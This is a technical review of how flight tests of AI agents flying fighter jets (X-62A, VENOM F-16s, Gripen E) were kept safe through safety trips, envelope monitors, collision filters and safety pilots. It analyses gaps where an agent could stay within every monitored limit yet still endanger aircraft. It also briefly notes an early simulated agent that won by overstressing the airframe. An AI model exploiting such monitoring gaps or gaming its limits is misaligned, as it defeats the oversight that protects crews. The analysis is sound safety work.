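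The long record of the trips is good evidence that the monitors and the disconnect work, but weaker evidence that they cover everything a learned controller might do. Earlier users of the aircraft were mostly engineers testing control laws they had designed, with a human pilot choosing the manoeuvres. An agent chooses its own manoeuvres, and may stay close to several limits at once or reach them in combinations that nobody flew in the 1990s. The same motion limits apply in either case, but an agent might still get the aircraft into trouble while staying within all of them, as happened when the NF-15B oscillated.

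### Air Combat Evolution: the simulated opponents

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. Its agents learned to move the stick, rudder and throttle through reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulated fights. In August 2020, the best agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft next, but it went straight to the X-62A, saving a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Small aircraft would have let the team see how the agents handled real air, sensors and delays with nobody on board. The team skipped that step because it trusted the protection on the X-62A, which then had to make up for the agents' lack of that experience.

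The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. ACE's agents fought computer-generated opponents at close range, while the laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for ACE. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours.

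These flights were the constructive stage of the build-up, so the agents could pull too hard or dive too low but had no opponent to collide with. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulation, which he considered normal when moving to real flight. He did not say whether any of these differences was serious enough to halt test points under the Air Force's rule on departures from simulation.

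The early simulated fights had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Hefron's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could win by maneuvering harder than a real F-16 could withstand. The developers added such rules before live flying began.

### The live F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. According to Kohler, the build-up went from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, then to nose-to-nose engagements. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) confirms the fights but gives no figures for them.

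The order makes sense as a way of managing the collision hazard. When the agent defends, the human pilot attacks from behind and largely controls how close the two aircraft get. That control passes to the agent when it attacks, and if it misjudges its approach, it could hit the aircraft ahead. In a nose-to-nose pass, both aircraft contribute to the closing speed, and neither has much time to react to the other's mistake.

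The second of these problems came up in testing. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that in early flights the pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers put it into the agent's training. An agent can close too fast while its load factor, roll rate and angle of attack are all normal, so a trip that monitored only those quantities would not have activated.

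Shield AI also lists two conditions for a "knock-it-off", the air crews' term for stopping an engagement: flying below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The released Air Force and DARPA accounts do not give these limits, so the contractor is the only source for them.

| Item | Figure | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| First AI flights, December 2022 | 12 | Official: Air Force Research Laboratory; shared with another programme |
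| ACE flights to September 2023 | 21 | Official: Kohler |
| Lines of software changed | Over 100,000 | Official: Kohler |
| Closest approach | 2,000 feet | Official: Kohler |
| Speed at that approach | 1,200 mph | Official: Kohler, without saying whether it is a closing speed |
| Minimum separation | 1,000 feet | Contractor only: Shield AI |
| Minimum altitude | 10,000 feet | Contractor only: Shield AI |

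It is unclear whether the count of 21 flights includes the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) gives the Defense Department's dates for these flights as December 2022 to September 2023, which could include the dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before them. None of the official accounts gives the number of flights or engagements against a live aircraft, which would be the most useful figure for judging the collision risk.

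The speed is also ambiguous. Air & Space Forces Magazine has the X-62A flying at Mach 2, which is implausible for a turning fight. The more natural reading is that two fighters, each flying at 600 mph, met head-on with a closing speed of 1,200 mph, or 1,760 feet per second. If they were 2,000 feet apart and pointed straight at each other, they would reach the 1,000-foot limit in under 0.6 seconds and collide in 1.1 seconds. The aircraft aim to pass to one side, so the real margin was larger. Still, a safety pilot who first noticed a problem at 2,000 feet would have had very little time to react, so the protection had to come from how the crews set up the pass beforehand.

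The agents themselves provided some of this protection. According to the Defense Department, the team developed new ways to train and test the agents for compliance with safety requirements, including flight envelope protection and avoidance of collisions with the ground and other aircraft. The War Zone describes such rules as "safety trips" within the agents, but they are a different safeguard from the aircraft's 200 monitored limits. The monitors apply those limits in the same way whichever agent is flying, whereas an agent learns to keep its distance through training and, as with the rest of its flying, can fail to do so in unfamiliar conditions.

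This distinction affects what the team has to check after changing the software. The War Zone reports that the team reprogrammed it nearly every day, and the changes averaged about 4,800 lines per flight. An official on the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme credited the safety trips with letting his team update its agents and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. A safety argument based on the trips still holds after each change, but a team that relies on the agent's trained separation has to test that separation again for every new agent.

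Shield AI says its agents went through simulation, then tests connected to real aircraft hardware, then supervised flight. To be ready for live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90% of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones, with further measures for smooth control and accurate gunnery. Shield AI also sought "near-zero" safety violations, which can conflict with winning, because an agent that charges in for a quick shot may win more often but fly less safely.

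### "Did not have to activate the safety switch"

Kohler reports that no test pilot needed the safety switch in any of the dogfights. Hefron said that the pilots on board the earlier flights never had to take control away from the AI either.

These statements concern the pilots' decisions. An automatic trip needs no decision by the pilot, so Kohler's sentence could be true of a flight with several trips in which the pilot never used the switch. The released accounts give no count of trips. Gray describes experiencing trips, but he has also flown with the system in other tests and does not say that any of the trips happened in the dogfights.

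An engagement can also end early without either protection acting, if one of the pilots calls a knock-it-off over the radio or the human in the F-16 turns away because the pass looks wrong. The human opponent was effectively an additional safeguard, because he or she was a skilled pilot who could see the agent's aircraft and had every reason to avoid it. If that pilot gave the agent extra room, the safety pilot had less reason to intervene. A log of each engagement's closest distance, any automatic trip and why the engagement ended would settle most of these questions.

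The claim still has some value, because the safety pilots had the authority to stop a fight and presumably would have used it if alarmed. A speaker in the programme video adds that nobody found a violation of the training rules, the limits that fighter pilots follow in practice combat. This is better evidence about the agents than the unused switch, because someone can check a recorded distance against a written rule afterwards. But it covers only a few fights, so it is weak evidence about rare failures.

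If no pilot took over during a nose-to-nose pass, the flights also did not show that this last safeguard would have worked in time there. Engineers would have to establish that separately, with deliberate disconnects like the ones in the NF-15B tests.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test. It calls the opponent a "simulated threat", while Shield AI says it was a crewed F-16. Both can be true if a real F-16 played the threat. But if the threat was only computer-generated, it posed no collision hazard, and the flight adds nothing to the evidence about live dogfights.

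### How unproven software flew at low risk

Gray told The Air Current that "every single flight test we've done" was low risk, meaning a risk "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". In the same interview he called the agents "completely unproven robots". The two descriptions are compatible because the risk rating is about harm to people and aircraft with every protection in place. The agent's quality affects the rating only where a protection depends on the agent.

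Under the Air Force table set out earlier, a test whose most credible mishap is the loss of a crewed fighter is low risk only if the chance of that mishap is below one in a million. No programme could demonstrate that with 21 flights. A safety board could still rate the test low risk if it judged that the protections make the outcome less severe. Suppose an agent pulls too hard, the trip disconnects it, and the worst credible result is an inspection for overstress. The table allows a low rating at a much higher probability when the damage is so far short of catastrophic.

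Gray's comparison with normal flying also matches how the Air Force counts hazards. A safety plan leaves out the ordinary dangers of flying a fighter unless the test makes them worse. "Low risk" therefore means that the agent adds little risk to flying that may already be dangerous.

Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" and pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the decades. A test as safe as a normal practice dogfight would therefore still carry a real chance of collision.

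The collision hazard is the hardest part of the rating to justify from the public accounts. The argument about overloads and loss of control relies on the trips, which have a long record and don't depend on the agent, but the argument about a nose-to-nose pass at 2,000 feet relies on the set-up of the pass, the two pilots and the agent's training. The Air Force has not said whether any of the 200 limits concerns the distance to another aircraft. If none does, the low rating relied partly on the learned behaviour of software that Gray called unproven, supported by the simulations and the earlier stages of the build-up.

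A speaker in the programme video said that the X-62A's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risks" with the agents. Technical risk here means the chance that the software performs badly, and a test team wants to be free to take that risk. A poor agent and an excellent one could fly under the same low risk rating, as long as the trips caught the poor one's errors. The rating is therefore no reason to fly either agent in an F-16 that lacks those trips. More broadly, Valpiani said that neither the civil nor the military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

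### HAVE REMY: evading a missile that wasn't there

In late 2025, the Test Pilot School flew agents that tried to evade a simulated surface-to-air missile. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the project, HAVE REMY, was named after the rat who steers a chef's movements in the film *Ratatouille*. The school's students worked on it with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division.

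The developers trained the agents in simplified simulations and varied the conditions at random, hoping that real flight would fall within the range the agents had trained on. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. *Aerospace America* reports that at least five reached the final phase, which consisted of about half a dozen live flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or roughly 17 per flight.

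On each flight, the crew took off manually, then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and started the run. The agent then took control. The run ended when the agent escaped the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. The crew then took over and set up another run or landed.

This account of how runs ended is clearer than the one the Air Force gave for the dogfights. Pilots routinely took control during each run, so the statement "the pilots never had to take over" would be meaningless here. It would be more useful to know how many of the 100 or more test points ended because the aircraft exceeded a safety parameter, but neither Aerospace America nor Lockheed Martin gives that number.

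Using a simulated missile removed the collision hazard of the live dogfights, but the manoeuvres were harsh. Lockheed Martin describes them as being at the limits of the X-62A's flight envelope, so the agents flew closer to the safety trips than in gentler tests. Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, called the flight "extremely nauseating". He recalled that on one run he expected the agent to bank left and pull, but it banked right and pushed, and the crew floated out of their seats under negative g before the aircraft dived.

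The aircraft may have stayed within every structural limit during that manoeuvre, but the crew were still in danger, including the safety pilot, who is the last safeguard. A safety pilot who is sick, or who braces for one movement and gets the opposite, is less able to recover the aircraft. A load-factor limit that only protects the wings might therefore be too high. The team would have to base the limit on what the pilot can tolerate without warning, and perhaps also limit how fast the load can change.

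HAVE REMY also tested software that measured how closely an agent's real flying matched its simulated flying. This could help apply the Air Force's rule for halting a test when the aircraft does worse than predicted. Without such software, someone has to make that comparison for a learned controller by eye or after landing. Lockheed Martin does not describe the software as able to disconnect the agent. Its engineers used recordings of real behaviour to reproduce problems in simulation and sent updated agents to the aircraft within hours.

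### HAVE HEAT: real sensor data

Until 2026, the agents on the X-62A were given their target's position and did not have to find it themselves. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot who built a simulator for such agents, lists the lack of real-world sensors among the aircraft's limitations. When the opponent was simulated, the computer supplied its exact position. In the 2023 dogfights, the live F-16's position presumably came from its own navigation data, sent over a radio link.

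HAVE HEAT changed this in April 2026. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. An agent used the pod's data on a live T-38 jet trainer to fly the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, written for the Air Force, confirms the month, the pod and the live infrared data but does not give the number of intercepts.

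The sensor added a new source of error to the agent's inputs. A pod can lose its target, follow the wrong aircraft or report a position late, and a well-trained agent will then fly smoothly towards the wrong place. Infrared tracking also measures direction well but has to estimate distance, because the sensor only receives heat and sends out no pulse to time.

An invented example shows why distance matters. An agent is set to stop closing on the T-38 at 3,000 feet, but its sensor overestimates distance by half, so it reads 3,000 feet when the T-38 is 2,000 feet away. The data are half a second old, and at a closing speed of 600 feet per second, the aircraft have closed another 300 feet in that time. The agent therefore begins to break off at 1,700 feet, although its data show 3,000. Its turn is gentle and doesn't reach any limit on load factor, roll rate or angle of attack.

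A separate monitor of the distance between the aircraft would catch this only if it had its own source of data. If the monitor and the agent both use the pod's track, one sensor error makes both fail. The team could send the monitor the T-38's position by radio, or rely on the two crews and the control room to watch the spacing. The team could also keep the aircraft at different altitudes, which would make an error in distance much less dangerous. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force do not say which of these the test used, and they give no minimum separation.

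The task was less demanding than a dogfight. The agent had to reach an intercept position, and the accounts do not mention a T-38 pilot trying to outfly it. Lockheed Martin calls the 27 intercepts successful, but a success rate cannot be calculated without the number of attempts. Ron Fehlen, who heads Skunk Works, said that the AI could close the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". Twenty-seven intercepts of one type of target, over eight flights in one month, are better evidence of effectiveness than of reliability.

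Alongside HAVE HEAT, the school ran a second programme on the same aircraft, HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler reports that it tested an agent from another supplier and "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking user-set limits. Such rules would extend run-time assurance beyond the aircraft's physical limits to the conditions of a particular test, perhaps including a minimum distance to another aircraft. The geofence flights of September 2024 had already done this for airspace boundaries. Kohler does not list the rules or report how often they took effect.

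## Ordinary fighters with a safety pilot: VENOM F-16s and the Gripen E

The X-62A could carry unproven agents because it had a protection system that ordinary fighters lack. Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, said in Defense One's *How Self-Flying F-16s Will Enable Future Fighter Drones* (2023) that the X-62A had a "safety wrapper" but few sensors, while a set of converted F-16s would add radar and electronic warning systems.

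In a standard fighter, the agent gets more information, but the test team starts with less protection. The team needs a new way to disconnect the agent, which won't have a record going back to the 1990s, and it may have one person in the cockpit instead of two. The US Air Force and DARPA dealt with this by adding equipment to F-16s. The Swedish manufacturer Saab relied on how it had already divided the Gripen E's software.

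### The VENOM autonomy kit

The American programme is VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model ("Viper" is a nickname for the F-16). It has six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (Svan, 2026). Several contractors built the autonomy kit under Air Combat Evolution, the programme behind the X-62A dogfights. The kit connects the agent to the flight controls and to the mission systems, which include the sensors (DARPA, 2026). King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* also describes an auto-throttle, added in the conversion so that the agent can control thrust.

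James Valpiani, who had moved from the Test Pilot School to DARPA, said the team did all this without changing the jet's core software. That helps the safety argument because the evidence from decades of F-16 tests and flying applies only to the software that flew. If the team had rewritten part of it to accept an agent's commands, they would have had to show again that the rest still worked. The unchanged software also gives the pilot something to fall back on, because an F-16 with the kit switched off should fly like any other.

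Both points have limits. Engineers designed the F-16's control laws for human pilots, but an agent could reverse a full stick command many times a second, and the software's excellent record under human commands doesn't cover inputs like that. The record doesn't cover the new hardware either. An auto-throttle that jammed at idle would endanger a single-engine jet however good the software was.

The pilot changes between human and AI control with one switch. On the AI flights, the pilot took off by hand, let the agent fly for most of the flight, and stood ready to take over. Brewer and King's *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing* quotes a squadron commander who said that pilots would also be able to start and stop specific algorithms. This is useful in a test, but in an emergency a pilot who stops the algorithm that steers may not realise that another one still controls the throttle.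 DARPA does not say whether the single switch turns off every AI function at once.

DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), an Air Force release, describes a test pilot flying solo. VENOM pilots monitor the agent and make sure the flight meets its test objectives. On the X-62A, the person in the front seat could concentrate on the experiment while the safety pilot sat behind. A VENOM pilot flying alone has both jobs, and may be looking at test data when the agent makes a mistake.

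### From simulation to AI control

The team introduced one source of risk at a time. The table combines the plan King described in April 2025 with the Air Force's account of what followed.

| When | Work | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| From 2024 | Faster-than-real-time simulated combat, one-on-one and later two-on-two | Poor decisions by the agent |
| After April 2025 | Kit and agent tested with an F-16 flight simulator | Commands that could harm the aircraft or pilot |
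| Before June 2026 | Months of ground tests on the engines, kit and instruments | Faulty installation |
| June 2026 | Flights to check the modified aircraft | Problems caused by the modification |
| July 2026 | An agent controls the aircraft in flight | Differences between simulated and real flying |

The simulations covered combat both within and beyond visual range. Engineers could run one scenario 1,000 times to study how the agent's decisions varied, which would never be practical in a flight programme, although all 1,000 runs shared the simulator's errors.

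The June flights tested the aircraft before an agent flew it, so if the throttle had behaved oddly, the team would have known that the agent wasn't responsible. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) shows a modified F-16 taking off on 26 June, and DARPA announced the AI flights on 16 July. The Air Force has not published the number of AI flights, their manoeuvres or their altitudes.

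### What limits does the kit enforce?

Neither the Air Force nor DARPA has published the kit's envelope limits or said whether it has automatic disconnects like the X-62A's safety trips.

King's description of the planned simulator tests comes closest to an answer. Engineers would confirm that the agent could not exceed its flight envelope, whatever commands it received, and that its own commands could not "break the aircraft or pilot". A disconnect could achieve this, but so could a limiter that trims excessive commands and leaves the agent flying.

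The F-16's flight control computer may provide some of the protection, since it already limits load factor and angle of attack for human pilots. Those limits would also apply to the agent if its commands enter the system at the same point as the pilot's stick commands. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the flight control computer moves the control surfaces and the auto-throttle controls thrust. The official accounts are less specific.

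King also reports that the tests would examine aggressive manoeuvres within the pilot's physical and physiological limits. The HAVE REMY flights later showed how rough an agent's flying can be on a crew. This hazard is more serious with a single pilot because nobody else on board can take over.

Simulator runs cannot cover every possible sequence of commands, so the claim that the agent can never leave its envelope depends on the design of the disconnect or limiter. Outsiders cannot judge how strong the claim is without a description of that design.

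### Several agents in the air

DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is meant to progress to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) still described long-range combat as the next step. No multi-aircraft VENOM flight appears to have been announced by December 2026. In November, Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) reported a formation flight of uncrewed combat aircraft.

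A flight with several AI-flown F-16s would lack a safeguard that the X-62A dogfights had. In those fights, a human flew the other aircraft and could turn away from a dangerous pass. If agents fly both aircraft, a safety pilot has to notice the danger and take control before turning away. Two safety pilots who take over at the same moment could also turn into each other, so the test plan would need to specify which way each pilot turns or keep the aircraft at different altitudes.

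### Centaur in the Gripen E

Saab and the German defence company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E in 2025, with funding from Sweden's defence procurement agency. Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. Helsing (2025) gives the same dates and places the flights over the Baltic Sea.

Some press accounts disagree with this. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E* (Felstead, 2025) dates all three flights to 28 May, which contradicts both companies. *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (Shephard, 2025) reports that the first two were "via a simulator". Saab says that Centaur was in the Gripen E for all three but specifies a real opponent, a crewed Gripen D, only for the third. Helsing says that a second Gripen was airborne as the opponent but does not say on which flights. Perhaps the aircraft flew every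 time and faced a simulated opponent on the first two flights, which would be the usual build-up from a simulated to a live opponent, completed in a week.

Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning, in simulated fights against versions of itself. Once the safety pilot switched it on, it had "full machine control", in Helsing's words. It manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, though the weapons were simulated. The pilot could take back control at any time. Both companies say that the aircraft handed control to Centaur, but Shephard describes commands "followed by a pilot", which might mean that the pilot did the steering. In that case, the pilot would have checked every command before it took effect, and the flights would have been much less risky.

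The team varied the starting distance and speed and sometimes cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur responded. A radar aircraft supplied both fighters with targeting data, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

Fighting at long range reduced the collision hazard. In an invented example, two fighters that start 20 nautical miles apart and fly straight at each other at 900 feet per second each would meet after a little over a minute. In the X-62A's closest pass, the equivalent time was about one second. A minute gives a safety pilot time to intervene, provided that the plan sets a distance at which every run must end, but Saab and Helsing have not published such a distance.

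Saab presents it as an advantage that these flights did not need a military test range or an experimental aircraft. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports that they took place in Swedish civil airspace. Without a test range, a team needs a reserved area or controllers to keep other aircraft clear. The companies do not say which they used.

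### Separating flight-critical from mission software

Saab's case for flying this way depends on how it built the Gripen E's software. Saab says about 10% of the code is flight-critical and the other 90% handles tactical tasks. AIN (2018) reported, well before Centaur existed, that engineers can upgrade the other systems without affecting flight-critical functions, and so avoid lengthy recertification tests. Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen* explains that applications run as separate components, rather like virtual machines, with a layer of platform software between them and the computers.

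Johan Segertoft, the head of Saab's Gripen business, told EDR Magazine's *Flexibility* that flight-critical software must run continuously for 1,000 years (about 8.8 million hours) with at most one error, and that even this error must not lead to a catastrophe.

Nobody claims anything similar for Centaur. Antoine Bordes of Helsing told The War Zone that the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 pilot years, nearly all of it in simulation. If a pilot flies 200 hours a year, that is 10,000 hours, or about 1/900 of the time Segertoft's standard requires. The agent was also training during those hours, so they would not count as a test even if the simulator were perfect.

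Separation is easiest when the mission software only needs information, as a moving map does. Acquisition Talk's *How the Saab Gripen fighter can rapidly develop and deploy software* (2022) notes that designers can often let mission software read flight data without letting it write any. An agent that steers the aircraft, such as Centaur, must also send commands to the flight-critical side. The separation can still prevent Centaur from overwriting the flight control software or using up its computing time, but it cannot detect that a correctly formatted command to turn left will bring the aircraft too close to another one. To catch such a command, the flight-critical side would need its own check on where the aircraft is going.

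Saab put the Centaur agent on the Gripen's own hardware. "We are not talking about a separate computer," Segertoft told Janes. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on the platform software that keeps applications apart. In a VENOM F-16, engineers can also inspect the physical boundary between the added kit and the rest of the aircraft.

### The worst possible command

The flight control software is the part to trust in both aircraft. Saab separated it from the agent, and the VENOM team left it unchanged. If the agent commands full stick deflection and full power at once, the software should keep the aircraft within its structural limits, as it would if a pilot did the same, so long as the agent's commands go through the same limits as the pilot's.

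There is a little flight evidence on this for the Gripen. According to Army Recognition's paraphrase, Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with Centaur, said that the agent used the full flight envelope without exceeding limits or causing disconnects. This suggests that the Gripen has some form of automatic disconnect.

A gentle command can be more dangerous than a violent one. If the agent starts a smooth turn towards an airliner, the flight control software will carry it out precisely. The safety case can then rely only on the pilot and the means of disconnecting the agent, which has to work even if the agent's computer has frozen. For VENOM's separate kit, engineers could show this fairly simply if the switch physically cuts the kit's commands. It would be harder if the switch only signals the kit's software to stop, and DARPA does not say which it does. In the Gripen,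 the disconnect would have to be on the flight-critical side, and Saab has not described it.

The pilot also has to realise that the turn is wrong. In combat beyond visual range, the pilot cannot see the opponent and depends on radar and data links, which belong to the mission side of the aircraft. The agent works on that side too, since VENOM's kit automates sensors as well as flight controls, and Centaur takes its inputs from the Gripen's own sensors. If the agent points the radar the wrong way, or if the agent and the pilot rely on the same faulty track, the pilot may see nothing unusual while every flight control works. The warning would then have to come by radio from the other pilot, a ground controller or an airborne radar crew.

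On the public evidence, Saab has the better-documented argument that an agent cannot damage the flight controls, because it designed and described the separation that protects them years before Centaur flew. VENOM has the simpler argument that the agent can be removed, because it uses a separate kit and its team checked the modified aircraft in flight before AI took control. If the agent gives a smooth command in the wrong direction, both programmes rely on a pilot who may be looking at the same faulty data.

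## Have Leash: a hazard analysis for a neural-network wingman

In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues published a hazard analysis for Have Leash, the planned formation test with a neural-network wingman described earlier. Public accounts of the VENOM and Centaur flights do not include one. In Have Leash, a safety filter would keep the wingman from hitting its crewed lead aircraft or leaving the test range. The team did the analysis before building the system, to find out what the design would need, and describes its tables of requirements as work in progress.

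In the manoeuvre, which pilots call a rejoin, the two aircraft start apart and the wingman flies to a point defined by its distance from the lead and its angle from the lead's tail. The point moves with the lead, and the rejoin succeeds if the wingman stays within a set distance of it for a set time. Turns make this harder because a wingman on the outside of the lead's turn has farther to go and must fly faster than the lead, while one on the inside must fly slower. If the network gets the speed wrong, the wingman will fall behind or drift towards the lead.

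### What has flown

The US Air Force Test Pilot School had already tried the manoeuvre with conventional software. In 2015, its Have Raider project tested whether the aircraft now called the X-62A could automatically find a lead aircraft, join up with it and fly formation, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own*. The aircraft's automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have stepped in, and the safety pilot was the main protection. Hobbs and colleagues drew on the STPA of that test, citing Montes's *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (2016). In a second Have Raider project, which Lockheed Martin (2017) announced, the same aircraft stood in for an uncrewed combat aircraft on a ground-attack mission.

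Nobody appears to have flown Have Leash itself. The closest simulation is in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), which Hobbs co-wrote. In it, an X-62A flown by a neural network headed toward another aircraft, and a filter changed the network's commands and prevented the collision. The network only had to hold level flight at a given altitude, heading and speed, not join a formation. The team left flight tests for later.

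The flights closest to Have Leash took place in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter on the X-62A that enforced a geofence, altitude limits and load-factor limits. A human pilot rather than a network gave the commands, and the team left collision avoidance for future work. The HAVE HEAT intercepts of 2026 used a learned controller to approach a live aircraft, but the public accounts mention no collision filter. As far as the public accounts show, each test lacked a part of Have Leash that matters to its safety argument.

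Other teams have used similar methods. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports an STPA done before learned agents first flew the uncrewed XQ-58A. A Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) recommends practices including run-time assurance, assurance cases and live-virtual-constructive testing.

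### One test point, from take-off to handover

The wingman carries at least two people, a safety pilot and a test engineer, who may also be a pilot. Human pilots take off and fly both aircraft to the range. The network stays off until the aircraft are inside the geofence and safely apart. The lead then begins a preplanned manoeuvre.

Staff in the ground control room choose the test point. The engineer selects it on board and activates the network and the filter together. The network then flies the wingman until the test point is complete, when the engineer switches the system off and the safety pilot flies the aircraft until the next one. The analysis covers only the time when the system is on.

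In operational use, the lead would tell the wingman where to fly. During the test, the engineer in the wingman enters the position for the lead. This removes a radio message that interference could corrupt, but the engineer could still enter the wrong position. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want someone to double-check the entry, perhaps as a checklist item, and require that the wingman not move to any unsafe point.

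The ground station, the lead's pilot and the wingman's crew may each stop the test at any time. The wingman's safety pilot has the final say because he or she should always be able to see the lead, while the lead's pilot may be unable to see a wingman behind. The envelope monitor can also end a test point automatically by passing control to the safety pilot.

### Five accidents and six hazards

Hobbs and colleagues start from five accidents, meaning losses that the people responsible for the test would not accept:

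- A1: death or injury
- A2: damage to property on the ground
- A3: damage to an aircraft, or its loss
- A4: the consequences of entering prohibited airspace
- A5: failure to achieve the goals of the mission

The safety analysis includes mission failure because the crew would then have to fly the test again and take the same risks.

| Hazard | Accidents it could lead to |
|---|---|
| H1: The aircraft gets too close to another aircraft or to terrain | A1, A2, A3 |
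| H2: The aircraft loses control | A1, A2, A3 |
| H3: The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| H4: The aircraft manoeuvres so hard that it harms the pilot or exceeds structural limits | A1, A2, A3 |
| H5: The aircraft loses its recorded data before engineers can retrieve it | A5 |
| H6: The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | A5 |

H4 comes from work on the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which was required to recover the aircraft without harming it or the pilot. H4 applies to the Have Leash filter as much as to the network, since a filter that avoids the lead aircraft with a violent pull could injure the crew.

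The team also interviewed people with a stake in the test and listed 14 "common cause scenarios", or conditions that could lead to one or more hazards. A loss of GPS contributes to H1, H3 and H6, because the filter needs accurate positions to avoid the lead and the boundary. A pilot who is distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious contributes to every hazard except the loss of data. In another scenario, the wingman forces the lead to change its path. The wingman could do this without breaking the minimum distance by crowding the lead until the lead's pilot turns away.

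### Three protective layers

The network sends its commands for pitch, roll, yaw and speed to the safety filter. The filtered commands go to a control selector, which connects either the filter or the safety pilot to the aircraft's controls. The envelope monitor controls which of the two the selector connects.

| Layer | What it monitors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and geofence filter | Distance to the lead; position relative to the boundary | Changes the network's command |
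| Envelope monitor | Quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor, roll rate and control-surface movement | Disconnects the network and the filter, and gives control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | The lead, other traffic, the instruments, the boundary and the soft constraints described below | Takes control |

On the X-62A, the envelope monitor is the system of safety trips used in the dogfights. It trips at its limits whether or not a manoeuvre is necessary. Suppose the filter pulls 4 g to avoid the lead and the monitor's limit is 3.5 g (both figures are invented). The monitor would disconnect the filter halfway through the manoeuvre, and the safety pilot would have to finish it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within the monitor's limits, but they leave open how large a buffer it needs to avoid frequent disconnects.

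Molnar and colleagues had to deal with this in simulation, where a run ended whenever the aircraft exceeded one of a list of limits much like the monitor's. They tuned the filter until it could avoid the other aircraft without exceeding any limit. This shows that the two layers can work together in the case they simulated, but they had no formal guarantee that the filter would keep the aircraft within the limits in other cases.

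The layers also share some equipment. The safety pilot's stick commands reach the selector directly, but the request to take over goes through the envelope monitor. A fault in the monitor could therefore disable both the automatic disconnect and the pilot's takeover. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to select the pilot and report the fault to them if it fails, and the selector to choose the pilot if it stops receiving commands from the filter. These rules help when the system can detect its own fault. If the monitor froze while still reporting that it was healthy, the pilot would need a way to disconnect the network that bypassed the monitor.

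Several dangers are left to the safety pilot alone:

- **Jet wash.** The disturbed air behind the lead could make the wingman lose control. The filter has no model of it, so the pilot must watch for paths that lead into it.
- **Other traffic.** The filter's written collision rule concerns only the distance to the lead. If a third aircraft comes close, the pilot takes over.
- **Losing sight of the lead.** The pilot must intervene if this lasts long enough for a collision to become possible.
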